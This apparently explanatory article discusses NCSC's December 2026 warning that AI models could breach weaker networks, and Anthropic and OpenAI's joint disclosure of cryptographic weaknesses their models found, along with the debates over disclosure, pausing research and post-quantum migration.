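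In its response to the Zero Energy result on 1 December, NCSC judged it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could break into some British company networks, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). The organisations most at risk were those that fall short of Cyber Essentials, a government-backed standard for basic security, or of the stricter framework for essential services. NCSC cautioned that the result did not prove that AI could reliably break into any hardened organisation, and thought that such attacks would probably be detectable.

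This is an expert inference from a simulated network, not a report of real attacks. NCSC's advice was more demanding than before. It told organisations to treat any assessment of their cyber risk from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date, take whatever they could off the internet, and patch the rest within hours instead of days. That deadline makes Chismon's problem worse, because companies have less time to check whether a patch will break something, while waiting to be sure gives attackers longer to study the patch and exploit the flaw.

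### A weakness that no patch can fix

In December 2026 the debate moved from software to cryptography, the mathematics that keeps online payments and private messages secret. On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. According to Anthropic (2026), the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics, have always existed and pose no immediate threat to the public.

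The usual practice of waiting for a patch before publishing a flaw doesn't work well here, because no vendor can patch a mathematical method. Everyone who relies on the method has to switch to a different one. NIST's post-quantum standards, which cryptographers designed to withstand quantum computers, are a suitable replacement. These standards use different mathematics, and the companies say the new weaknesses don't affect the standards.

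The two companies therefore announced that the weaknesses exist but withheld how and exactly when they found them. This approach works better than it would for a software flaw, because a defender doesn't need to understand the weakness to know the remedy. But the companies also did not name the affected methods. An organisation with hundreds of systems can't move them all at once, and without the names it can't tell which to move first. Anthropic and OpenAI can tell, and they have brought their own moves forward from several years away to the first half of 2027.

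The official warnings were also hard to interpret. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) compares two notices from 2 December. In one, the NSA and two other federal bodies saw no immediate and widespread threat. In the other, the NSA alone called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information. Both can be true if the danger is serious but some way off, but a reader who saw only one notice would have had a very different idea of the urgency depending on which it was.

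The public learned about the discoveries months after officials did. VandeHei reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had been discussing them privately with the government since the summer. The companies had not broken encryption in current use, but they believed they plausibly could with enough computing power.

Accounts differ on what the government asked the companies to do. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) summarises a New York Times account based on people familiar with the matter. In that account, the NSA asked both companies to stop their cryptography research and leave any further work to a small team that coordinates closely with the agency. VandeHei also reports a request to pause, but found it unclear whether every company had complied. The joint statement does not mention such a request. *NSA says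 it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026) reports that the NSA disputed the reports on 8 December.

A day before the joint statement, Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT professor who won the Turing Award for work on cryptography, argued against slowing such research. Goldwasser's *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026) argues that attempts to break cryptography make it stronger, and that discoveries will not stay inside one country or a few laboratories. She favours careful disclosure. EconoTimes' *Goldwasser Urges Faster Post-Quantum Preparation as AI Advances* (2026) reports her view that the findings do not show that current encryption is failing, but make it more urgent for organisations to have defences they can change quickly.

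The joint statement supports her main point. Two companies independently found weaknesses within a few months of each other, so a third group with a similar model could probably do the same. A pause in the United States would not stop a laboratory elsewhere from looking. The companies cite her on this, though they also have an obvious interest in being free to continue.

Her argument does less to address the fear of theft. An adversary that would need a year to make the discovery could get it in a day by stealing the files, and more complete research would give a thief more to take. A small, closely guarded team would reduce that risk without ending the work. The companies responded by restricting access to the findings, tightening security around their most capable models and strengthening the safeguards that stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.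 Outsiders cannot judge whether that is enough. The NSA is not a neutral judge, because it collects intelligence partly by breaking other countries' codes and could benefit from knowing about a weakness that others don't know about.

Defenders have little time even if nobody steals anything. Open models have trailed closed ones in hacking by roughly four to seven months. If the gap in mathematics is similar, freely available models might be able to find the same weaknesses in 2027. Anthropic and OpenAI, which know exactly what is wrong and employ many engineers, expect to need until the middle of that year to move their own systems. A regional bank or a water company that starts with less information will probably take longer. Moving also will not protect encrypted messages that attackers have already recorded, because they can keep them until a way to read them appears.
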